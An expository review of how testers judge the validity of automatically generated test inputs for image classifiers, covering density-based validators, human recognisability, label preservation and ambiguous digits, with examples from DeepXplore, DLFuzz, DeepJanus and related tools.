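# Kinds of Validity for Generated Neural Network Test Inputs

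## Why a neural network needs its test inputs checked

A test input generator is a program that produces new inputs meant to make a neural network fail. A network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples, so developers can't find its faults by reading the source code and instead run the network and check its answers. They usually hold back some of the labelled examples during training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Those examples come from the same source as the training data and rarely cover everything the network will face after release, and labelling more by hand is slow and expensive. Generators can produce extra tests quickly. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepXplore* that their tool needed about a second on an ordinary laptop to produce each input that exposed an error. Such a failure counts against the network only if the input was a fair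 test, and testers have used the word "valid" for several standards of fairness.

### Software that can refuse an input

Conventional programs usually specify in advance which inputs are valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain that an input is valid if it satisfies the program's preconditions, the requirements its inputs must meet. Their example is a function that computes square roots of real numbers, which requires a number that is not negative. If the function is given −4, it raises an exception. That value can still serve as a test, because raising the exception is the correct response.

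Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, give the contrast with neural networks a formal shape. They write the specification of an ordinary component as

S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}

The input is a list of n numbers. The output is either a list of m numbers or e, the error behaviour intended for invalid inputs. S therefore splits the possible inputs into a valid set V and the rest, for which the correct output is e. Code that implements S typically first checks whether the input is in V, then runs either the functional logic or the error handling.

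A neural network is a function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, and e has dropped out. Training aims at a network that satisfies

Pr(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

where i is an input and ε is the error rate that the developers will tolerate. The condition constrains the network on V and nowhere else. An input from outside V passes through the same layers, activates many of the same neurons, and produces an answer of the usual form. Developers could train a network to detect invalid data, but Dola and colleagues note that this is uncommon, and that even then nothing in the network's structure would force the detection apart from the rest of the computation.

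The last layer of an image classifier usually applies softmax, a function that converts raw scores into one number per class, each between 0 and 1, with all of them adding up to 1. The class with the largest number is the prediction, so a digit classifier labels any array of the right shape as one of ten digits, whatever the array depicts. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a classifier of animal pictures receives a photograph of a car and returns the name of an animal without raising an exception. Low confidence scores don't reliably identify such inputs either. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) cites earlier work showing that it is fairly easy to construct an image that resembles noise but that a network classifies as a cheetah with high confidence.

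The overwhelming majority of possible inputs are also of this kind. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, and Kang and colleagues observe that most of them look like static. A program that searched this space freely for errors could find any number of them, but a developer would learn almost nothing from them about how well the network reads digits.

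Dola and colleagues list several problems with invalid tests. The tests take time to generate and run, but developers learn little from them about how the network does its job. Developers also have to sort the reported failures by hand, and may give up on a tool that reports too many meaningless images. Invalid tests can also distort coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. In ordinary code, an invalid input exercises only the input check and the error handling. A network has no separate code for handling invalid inputs, so they can raise its coverage score (commonly the share of neurons that the tests activate) and make a poor test set look thorough.

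### How a generator works

Generators avoid static by starting from a seed, an existing labelled input known to be good. The generator changes the seed, runs the network on the result and compares the network's answer with the expected label, which is the answer the tester counts as correct. If the two differ, the generator reports a failure.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, spell out one version of this loop. Their program first runs the classifier on the unaltered seed and stops if the answer is already wrong, since the aim is to find a slight change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. It then makes a population of slightly altered versions and scores each image x by

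fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than the expected one

where σ_i(x) is the softmax output for class i. Suppose the expected label is 5. An image that gets 0.70 for 5 and 0.20 for 3 scores 0.50. If a further change brings these to 0.45 and 0.50, the score is −0.05, and a negative score means that the classifier now prefers another class. The program keeps the lowest-scoring versions, recombines them and alters them again. When a round brings no improvement it doubles the size of the alterations. It returns the first image with a negative score, or gives up when its budget of rounds runs out.

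The classifier's output steers this entire search. The score falls when the classifier misreads a good 5, but it falls just as readily when the alterations have turned the 5 into a 3 and the classifier reads it correctly. Maryam and colleagues keep the altered values within the range seen during their image generator's training to avoid unrealistic pictures, but that limit does not ensure that the picture stays in its original class.

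Some generators also alter their own outputs again. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a loop in which an altered input that increases coverage can become the seed for another round. Small changes can then add up to a large one, so several tools keep an altered image only if it is within a fixed distance of the original seed.

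### The borrowed label

The comparison step needs a correct answer for a newly generated image. Software testers call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right output for a test. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) write O(x) for the correct label of input x, so a test fails if the network's prediction for x differs from O(x). But nobody has a program that computes O; if they did, they would not need to train a network to approximate it. People could label every generated image, but that would remove most of the benefit of generating them automatically.

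So generators reuse the seed's label. They assume that O(x_new) = O(x_seed) and count any other prediction as an error. To justify the assumption, Dunn and colleagues require the change to meet a similarity constraint, which they define as a condition that guarantees the correct label stays the same. No tool can evaluate that condition directly, because doing so would again require O. Tools instead check a distance, requiring the change p to satisfy ‖p‖ ≤ ε for some small ε that the tester picks. A small distance makes it likely, but not certain, that the correct label stays the same, and the inference becomes weaker as the permitted changes become larger and more interesting.

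*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, warns that if the true label does not stay the same, the classifier "might in fact be predicting the correct label". The group had human judges vote on the images, and the 2021 paper reports that about 80% of generated tests kept the label of their seed. The group considers that high enough to reveal faults. It is high enough to show that faults exist, since that takes only a handful of sound failures. But a tester who used the raw number of failures to estimate how often the network errs, or to rank two networks, would have roughly one doubtful case in five.

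### Five tools in three families

The tools that recur in this literature differ mainly in what they change. One family edits pixel values directly:

- DeepXplore brightens or darkens the image, covers part of it with a rectangle, or adds small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens.
- DLFuzz, which Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, introduced, adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

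Another family of methods uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images similar to those in a dataset. The model builds each image from a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes the image's main features. Small changes to this vector can alter shape or style across the whole image.

- SINVAD uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses an image into a latent vector and the other rebuilds it; the tool changes the vector and rebuilds the image.
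- Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues, adjusts the activations inside an image generator, where early layers govern the shape and position of objects and later ones govern edges, colours and materials.

The last family edits an explicit model of the input:

- DeepJanus, from Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, traces a digit into smooth curves, moves the control points of those curves and redraws the result as a 28 × 28 image.

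Most newer generators add to the group that uses generative models. Maryam and colleagues, for instance, added diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step.

The tools also get their labels from different sources. DeepJanus starts from digits that people have labelled. Feature Perturbations generates an image of a given class and takes that class as the correct label. DeepXplore accepts unlabelled seeds. It starts with an image that several networks classify the same way and looks for a change that makes them disagree. DLFuzz needs only one network and uses that network's prediction for the seed as the expected label, so the label may be wrong.

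Guo and colleagues argue that if the seed and its altered copy receive different answers, at least one answer must be wrong, which is true only if both images have the same correct label. They therefore kept their changes tiny, then looked through all 366 images that DLFuzz had produced and found none that had changed identity. This is good evidence that imperceptible noise preserves the label, but it does not apply to tools that reshape the object. The cross-check in DeepXplore rests on a similar assumption, because when two networks disagree about an image that shows no digit, there is no correct answer to judge them against.

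Experiments with these tools rely heavily on three public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 × 28 pixels, of handwritten digits centred on a black background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains about 600,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, of digits from photographs of house number plates. Some of these images also show a neighbouring digit. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and testers mostly use a subset called ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes such as "cat" and "pizza".

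### One altered 5

In their DeepJanus paper, Riccio and Tonella altered two handwritten 5s from MNIST until each of two classifiers, one accurate and one poor, got them wrong. The images that the poor classifier got wrong were still plainly 5s. Of the two that the accurate one got wrong, one had its upper part closed into a loop and could pass for a 9, and the other no longer resembled any digit. A failure log would list all four as misclassified 5s. The example also suggests that checking matters more as networks get better, because the easy failures disappear and the search has to alter the seed image more to find one.

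A human tester can see the differences among these images but needs a stated standard to act on them, and a neural network has no precondition to serve as one. The two papers that draw the contrast with ordinary software replace the precondition with different standards. Dola and colleagues count inputs as valid if they come from the distribution that the training examples represent. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. They add that validity is separate from realism, which is how much an input looks like a real recording, since an edited picture of a dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal.

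Suppose a generator has altered a handwritten 5 until the network classifies it as a 3. Four questions help determine whether this was a fair test.

An image has distributional validity if it is likely under the training distribution, according to some model of that distribution. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training data supposedly come.

A generated test input has semantic validity if a competent person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes, which for digit recognition are the digits from 0 to 9.

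Label preservation holds if a generated image has the same correct label as its seed. For example, an image generated from a 5 must still be a 5.

A generated test input has operational relevance if it could arise in the system's intended use, such as reading postcodes from scanned envelopes.

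## Likely under the training data

An input has distributional validity if its estimated density under the training distribution reaches a threshold. In symbols, an image x passes when

p̂(x) ≥ τ

Density is probability per unit of volume, p̂ is a model fitted to the training data, and τ is a chosen cut-off. The true distribution is unknown, so whether an input counts as valid depends on the choice of both p̂ and τ. Many tools replace p̂(x) with a score that is easier to compute.

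The argument for the rule is that the classifier probably saw too few examples in a sparse region to decide reliably there (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*). The rule is still in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) lists a likelihood threshold as one common approach to out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs that did not come from the source of the training data.

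### From an image to a score

The validators that testers use most get their score from a variational autoencoder, the pair of networks with which SINVAD makes its images. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, turned it into a detector. They train it on normal data only, and then process a new image x in four steps:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent vector. These describe a cloud of plausible codes for the image.
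2. The program draws L codes, z₁ to z_L, from that cloud.
3. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel.
4. The program computes how likely the original pixels are under those values and averages over the L codes.

The result is

score(x) = (1/L) Σ log p(x | z_l)

For continuous pixel values, An and Cho use a normal distribution, so a pixel of brightness x contributes −½[(x − μ)²/σ² + log σ² + log 2π] to the score. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel has brightness 0.9 and σ = 0.1. If the decoder's mean μ is 0.8, the pixel adds 0.88 to the score. If the mean is 0.3, the pixel subtracts 16.6. With σ = 0.5, the same error subtracts only 0.95, because a large σ indicates a pixel that varies widely. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct training images from a short latent vector, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly,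 which lowers their scores.

An and Cho call this score the reconstruction probability. They argue that it makes thresholds easier to set than a raw error does, since 1% means 1% for any data. That argument fails for continuous pixels, where the quantity is a density and can exceed 1 (the 0.88 above is the logarithm of 2.4). It isn't quite the density of x either. Training a variational autoencoder maximises a lower bound on the log density:

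log p(x) ≥ −KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + E[log p(x|z)]

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the image's distribution of codes is from the model's prior distribution over codes. The score omits this term and estimates the last term, so an image with a very unusual code can score well if the decoder reconstructs it accurately.

### Where to put the threshold

Dola and colleagues set their threshold with the help of a second dataset that stands for invalid inputs. They require it to have the same image size as the training data and entirely different categories. Their validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), scores images from both datasets and tries a range of thresholds. It keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

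F = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of rejected images that are really foreign, and the recall R is the share of foreign images that the validator rejects.

For MNIST they chose FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, also 28 × 28 pixels. The best threshold had an F-measure of 0.99, rejecting 0.3% of the genuine test digits and letting through 1.42% of the clothing pictures. For SVHN they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. The best threshold there had an F-measure of 0.94, rejecting 2.4% of the house numbers and letting through 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

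These figures measure how well the validator distinguishes digits from shirts. When the scores of two datasets hardly overlap, a wide band of thresholds separates them almost equally well. The scores of distorted digits, which are neither ordinary digits nor shirts, may fall inside that band. Riccio and Tonella call the choice of the second dataset critical because the threshold depends on it.

SelfOracle needs no second dataset. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) built it, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, to warn a self-driving car that conditions have become unfamiliar. An autoencoder rebuilds each camera frame, and the score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so here a high number is bad. The developers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training frames. A tester then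 picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold follows:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is now the cumulative distribution of the fitted gamma curve. On one set of driving frames the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which means an average error of 15/392, or about 0.038. Setting ε to 0.01 puts θ near 0.065.

The expected false alarm rates held up reasonably well. When Stocco and colleagues ran simulated cars in familiar conditions, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms 4.6% of the time at the 5% setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting. But ε controls only how many familiar inputs the tester wrongly rejects. The number of unfamiliar inputs accepted depends on what those inputs are, and the training data contain no information about them.

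### Three generators and two validators

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to the output of three generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which combines actual runs of a network with symbolic reasoning about inputs that would raise coverage. They tested four MNIST classifiers and four SVHN classifiers, with accuracies between 94.69% and 99.08%. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 random test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and was allowed to run for up to 12 hours.

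The autoencoder rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely between generators. To test how much the results depended on the autoencoder, the researchers repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and computes a density directly.

| Generated tests | Rejected by the autoencoder | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
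| DeepXplore, covered rectangle (MNIST) | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, changed lighting (MNIST) | 94% and 63% for two networks, under 1% for two | a high share |
| DeepXplore, small black patches (MNIST) | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz (MNIST) | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for one | all |
| DLFuzz (SVHN) | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepConcolic (both datasets) | all | all |

The two validators agree about DeepConcolic and the black patches but disagree about DLFuzz. For one of the four MNIST networks, the autoencoder accepted nearly every DLFuzz image, while PixelCNN++ accepted none.

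The calibration results gave no sign of this. PixelCNN++ also reached an F-measure of 0.99 on digits against clothes, and wrongly rejected only 0.14% of the genuine digits. The faint noise that DLFuzz adds may explain the result. The background of an MNIST digit is almost perfectly black, so a model that predicts pixel by pixel can put nearly all its probability on black there, and a trace of noise across hundreds of pixels then greatly lowers the image's likelihood. The same noise would have less effect on an autoencoder that allows more variance per pixel. Dola and colleagues concluded that the number of invalid tests is sensitive to the generative model, although they saw the same general trend in both models. A shared trend is hard to see for DLFuzz, and "42% invalid" is best read as 42% rejected by one autoencoder at one threshold.

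They also measured coverage, using neuron coverage and three finer measures based on how each neuron's output compares with its range on the training data. Across eight networks, three generators and four measures, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. On the smallest network, adding rejected DeepXplore tests to accepted ones raised neuron coverage from 0.692 to 0.808.

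The 72% is inflated by DeepConcolic, which supplies a third of the comparisons. It produced no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not have lower coverage than its accepted ones. Without DeepConcolic, the share is just under 60%, including a few ties where neither group covered anything. That is still enough to show that high coverage doesn't indicate that the tests resemble the training data.

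The researchers then built the validator into the search. They added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that each step pushes the image towards both a failure and a higher score, and they kept only images above the threshold. From 200 seeds per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as plain DeepXplore for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. "Valid" again means accepted by the same autoencoder that guided the search, so the experiment shows a gain in efficiency but gives no separate evidence that the images were better tests.

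### The densest point is not a typical one

A better model would not remove every difficulty. Suppose that the training distribution were known exactly and were as simple as possible: a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. Its log density is

log p(x) = −392 log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The log density is highest at the origin, where ‖x‖² is zero. For a random sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 784 and the log density averages 392 nats (natural-log units) below the peak, a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰ in density. Yet samples practically never fall near the origin. Their typical distance from it is about √784 = 28, and nearly all lie between 26 and 30. The density falls with distance, but the volume at radius r grows like r⁷⁸³, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 28.

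A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean. A Gaussian fitted to images of handwritten digits would therefore be densest at their pixel-by-pixel average, a grey smudge that isn't a recognizable digit. Any density threshold that accepted a real digit would also accept the smudge.

One remedy is to reject inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a test of this kind that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed. It accepts an input if its log density is close to the average log density of the distribution. For a single input,

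|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

where H, the entropy, is minus that average and ε is here a tolerance. In the Gaussian example the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so the origin, 392 nats too high, fails at any sensible setting. DAIV has only a lower limit and would not catch such a case.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Typicality fixes the problem in the Gaussian example, but Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that also applies to typicality. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the representation chosen for the data.

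Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Small values are rare, and a tester who rejects the sparsest 1% of the distribution rejects everything below x = 0.1. Now record y = x² instead. No information is lost, since anyone can take the square root to get x back. But the probability that y is at most t equals the probability that x is at most √t, which is t. So y is uniform, with density 1 everywhere, and the sparse region has disappeared. The general rule for a reversible change f of a single number is

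p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

and here it gives 2x / 2x = 1. In several dimensions the Jacobian determinant of f, which measures how much f stretches volume at a point, replaces the derivative.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any ranking of the inputs, there is a reversible change of coordinates under which density produces exactly that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while the distribution as a whole stays the same. Typicality tests are also sensitive to the choice of coordinates, because in coordinates where the data are uniform, every point has exactly the average log density and passes.

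Their illustration is a generated image in which nearly all pixels are shades of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person looking for the odd ones out would pick the white pixels. But the near-black shades cover a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

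Le Lan and Dinh conclude from this that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a reversible change of coordinates shouldn't alter which inputs count as anomalies. Density thresholds violate this principle. Camera settings and image processing already make such changes to real pictures, usually for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Stored images are discrete, and relabelling discrete values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not directly apply to discrete data, but they reply that someone still had to decide which inputs count as the same. They also discuss concurrent work that attributes the failures of density scores to badly fitted models. That work assumes that normal and foreign data never overlap, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise, however slight, to either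 dataset makes the two overlap everywhere.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) agree that density depends on the space, but ask when it is still the right score. If foreign inputs have density q and training inputs have density p, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best possible detector ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x). When q is constant, this is the same as ranking by low p, so thresholding density is optimal if foreign inputs spread uniformly over the chosen space.

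Foreign inputs drawn uniformly from raw pixel space look like static. A density threshold on pixels is therefore ideal for rejecting static, but no modern generator produces such images. DLFuzz and DeepJanus produce slightly or moderately altered digits, which are far from uniformly distributed in pixel space.

The same reasoning suggests putting an explicit q in the denominator. Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that a ratio of likelihoods between two datasets is the principled test and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a patch. The ratio also does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them divides p and q by the same factor. However, someone must specify what foreign inputs look like. DAIV already requires a foreign dataset but uses it only to set the threshold, so its score still depends on the coordinates.

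### When foreign data score higher

These objections also matter in practice, because Nalisnick and colleagues found that density models often failed on real images. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities through a series of reversible transformations, and reported its results in bits per dimension. This is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a higher density.

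After training on FashionMNIST, Glow needed an average of 2.958 bits per pixel value to encode unseen clothing images, but only 1.833 for MNIST digits. Over 784 pixels, the difference is about 880 bits, so the model assigned a typical digit about 2⁸⁸⁰ times the density of a typical garment. After training on CIFAR-10, it needed 3.464 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for images of house numbers. Histograms showed that likelihoods were shifted upward across the whole foreign dataset, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN showed the same pattern.

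The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Dola and colleagues knew this and chose MNIST and SVHN as their training sets because models trained on them avoid the problem. We can therefore learn little about other datasets from their calibration. If a tester swapped the roles and tried to validate tests for a clothing classifier with digits as the foreign set, the digits would receive higher density than the clothes, and no lower limit on density could separate them.

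For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the location and variance of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's density. This can happen as in the Gaussian example, where data that vary little and lie close to the centre get a higher density than the model's own samples. Other researchers attribute the gap to image complexity, because plain, smooth pictures take few bits to encode whatever they show.

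Remedies soon followed, and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a 2023 survey, covers several. One combines the density with the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. Another subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity from its code length under the model, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of the kind Zhang and Wischik recommend.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly narrowed the failure down without removing it. Järve and colleagues suspected that the problem came from modelling pixels, so they modelled the density of a classifier's internal features instead. They report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one; 50% is guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the exact density of the features reached 93% against SVHN, the pair on which pixel densities had failed, and 86% against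 CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.

The same method did poorly on harder data. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 52% against closely related foreign images, barely above chance, while a plain Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 71%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also uses learned representations instead of pixels.

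The problem may occur mainly in images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data. Opinion on the theory has moved towards Le Lan and Dinh. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, states that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. Järve and colleagues also cite other researchers' proof that no method can learn to detect every kind of foreign data from familiar data alone.

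### A new class or a new style

Features work better than pixels partly because a classifier's features omit much of the information its task doesn't need. This raises the question of which departures from the training data a validator should detect.

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, distinguish two kinds of change in an image. A detector should flag a change in what the image shows, such as an animal of an unknown species, but not a change in the camera or the image compression, because a good classifier ought to handle those. Which changes count as anomalies depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes. A program that recognises objects should still identify the bed, and if the kitchen made it less confident, that would show a bias.

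Ahmed and Courville criticise the habit of testing detectors on two unrelated datasets. Such datasets differ in many incidental ways, and they found that trivial methods could tell them apart reasonably well. They propose leaving out one class during training and then checking whether the detector flags it. For harder cases they suggest closely related classes from ImageNet, including six kinds of spider and ten kinds of car. The images are otherwise much the same, so the detector has to respond to the class.

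DAIV is calibrated in the way they criticise. Digits and clothes differ in class, but also in how much of the frame they fill and how much grey they contain, and a threshold that separates them may depend entirely on such visual differences. Suppose a generator thickens the strokes of a 5 until they look like marker pen. Only the style has changed, but the density may drop sharply if few people in the training set wrote that way. A handwritten letter S belongs to none of the ten classes, but many an S has almost the same pixels as a 5 and could easily score higher than the thick 5. The density combines style and class in a single number, so the tester cannot tell from it which has changed.

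### What a density check can support

Distributional validity is still useful because developers trust a network based on its accuracy on held-out examples. That accuracy gives them reason to expect similar results on further inputs from the same source, but it guarantees nothing about inputs from elsewhere. If the density model is sound, distributional validity identifies the inputs on which the training data give reason to expect correct behaviour.

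Whether an input is likely under the training data affects how a developer interprets a failure. If the network misclassifies an image that closely resembles its training data, more data of the same kind may not help, and the fault may lie in the network or its training. If the image comes from a region where training data is sparse, the network probably had too little to learn from, though whether testers should discard such failures is a separate question. Even where training data is dense, the network can be expected to perform well only on average. With 99% accuracy on familiar inputs, it still gets one in a hundred wrong, and a generator that searches for those errors can find them without contradicting the accuracy figure.

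Dola and colleagues also suggest using a detector to give a neural network the error response that ordinary software has. The detector would check each input before it reaches the network, return an error for any it classifies as out of distribution, and pass on the rest. Developers would then test the network only on inputs that the detector accepts, and test the detector on a much wider range.

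## Recognisable to a person

A density score can rank a handwritten S above a 5 drawn with a thick pen, a mistake that a literate person would not make. Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity instead requires a person to be able to "confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". Guo and colleagues, in their survey, describe it as common practice to look through generated images and check that people can recognise them and label them with confidence. But Riccio and Tonella's wording leaves the tester to decide which labels are available, who reads the images and how sure the reader must be, and each decision can change whether the same image counts as valid.

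### Labels and readers

Whether an image is valid depends on the task's labels. A sharp photograph of a car is valid for a classifier of vehicles but invalid for a classifier of animals, however easily people recognise the car. People can easily remember ten digit classes, but nobody can keep the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K in mind. Riccio and Tonella gave their ImageNet judges four answers: the expected class (pizza), the class that the network had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". *DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reuses and extends this collection of judged images, and treats only the last answer as a sign of an invalid image. A clear picture of an object outside the 1,000 classes therefore counts as valid, although the task has no label for it. A catch-all class weakens the standard further. If the task is to sort pictures into "car"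 and "not a car", a person can confidently label pure static as "not a car", so almost nothing is invalid.

Riccio and Tonella's full definition mentions "human domain experts" first and then simply "a human", and the judges in their experiment were crowd workers. Who judges hardly matters for digits, since anyone who can read is an expert, but it can change the result for chest X-rays. Most crowd workers could judge only whether the image shows a chest, because the classifier's labels are diagnoses and only a trained reader can say whether the lungs show pneumonia.

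People can't recognise some data at a glance, such as a raw radar return or a row from a table of loan applications. An expert can check the row against rules, for example that an applicant aged 30 can't have worked for 25 years. Guo and colleagues list both recognisability and such domain-specific requirements among the things human inspectors check. These rules work like the preconditions of ordinary software. They exclude impossible rows, but even when a row satisfies them all, the expert may be unable to assign its label, which is whether the applicant will repay.

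Numerical answers cause a related difficulty. Riccio and Tonella suggest that testers could extend their method to steering angles by counting a prediction as a failure when its error exceeds a threshold. This threshold doesn't define a valid input, though. A driver who sees the road clearly still couldn't name the right angle in degrees, so the human answer would need a tolerance too.

### Plainly a dog and plainly fake

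Riccio and Tonella separate validity from realism. Under their distinction, a photograph of a dog edited to have bright green fur is a valid input for an animal classifier because it still clearly shows a dog, even though it is obviously fake. The car photograph is entirely realistic but invalid for that classifier.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), which introduces a generator called HyNeA, applies a stricter standard, under which a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even though people may be able to identify the object in it. The researchers asked people to rate each image's realism from 1 to 5 and to say separately whether it contained an object of the named class. On a scale from 0 to 1, HyNeA's images averaged 0.79 for presence and 0.75 for realism. One older generator scored 0.46 for presence and 0.44 for realism, and another scored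 0.29 and 0.39.

The three generators ranked in the same order on both measures, so realism and recognition mostly increased together in this experiment. But averages can't show how many individual images resembled the green dog. Whether such images make fair tests depends on the product. Users of a phone app may well upload cartoons, but a car's camera will rarely capture one except on a billboard.

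### A digit with two readings

If the top of a handwritten 4 nearly closes, some readers will see a 9. Under Riccio and Tonella's wording the image looks invalid, because nobody can confidently choose one label. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, classify it differently. They write P(c | x) for the probability that input x belongs to class c, and they call x truly ambiguous if

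P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

An invalid input has no true label, so P(c | x) is 0 for every class. An ambiguous input has a label such as "0.5 for 4, 0.5 for 9", so it lies inside the valid input space. The two definitions conflict on this image, though Tonella is an author of both papers.

The later definition is more useful for testing because it lets a tester accept both 4 and 9 and still record a failure if the network answers 7. Treating the image as invalid would discard that test, and accepting only the seed's label would count a reasonable 9 as an error. The tester still needs a cut-off, because the formula, taken literally, also covers an image that is 99.9% likely to be a 4. Weiss and colleagues kept generated test images only if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the most uneven split they allowed was 0.625 to 0.375.

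In their medical example, a network examines ultrasound images for cancer. One scan shows an implant, which is rare in the training data, but a doctor can still read it. A second scan is ordinary but contains too little information to tell whether there is cancer, so a probability would help the patient decide whether to have further tests. A third image isn't an ultrasound, and the system should reject it. A tester who discarded the second scan as invalid would lose a case that doctors see regularly and in which an overconfident answer could do harm.

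Ambiguous digits are scarce in MNIST. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 test images, out of 10,000, that a classifier was least certain about and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were clear to people but hard for the classifier to label, so a classifier's uncertainty is poor evidence that an image is ambiguous.

AmbiGuess generates additional ambiguous images. It trains an autoencoder on two classes, say 4 and 9, and forces their latent codes into two well-separated clusters. Decoding a point from the gap between the clusters produces an image with features of both digits. Another network, trained along with the autoencoder, estimates how strongly the point belongs to each cluster, and these estimates serve as the two class probabilities.

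Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary digits and AmbiGuess images gave the more probable label for 53% of new AmbiGuess images, and their two highest-ranked labels were the intended pair for 95%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifiers had learned from the same generator and could have picked up its conventions. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits ranked the intended pair highest in 32% of cases. The researchers checked 300 images by hand and considered few of the digits bad, but they left a proper experiment with human judges to future work. That experiment matters because a person may see no digit at all in one image meant to lie between 1 and 4, even though someone who knows the intended digits can find both.

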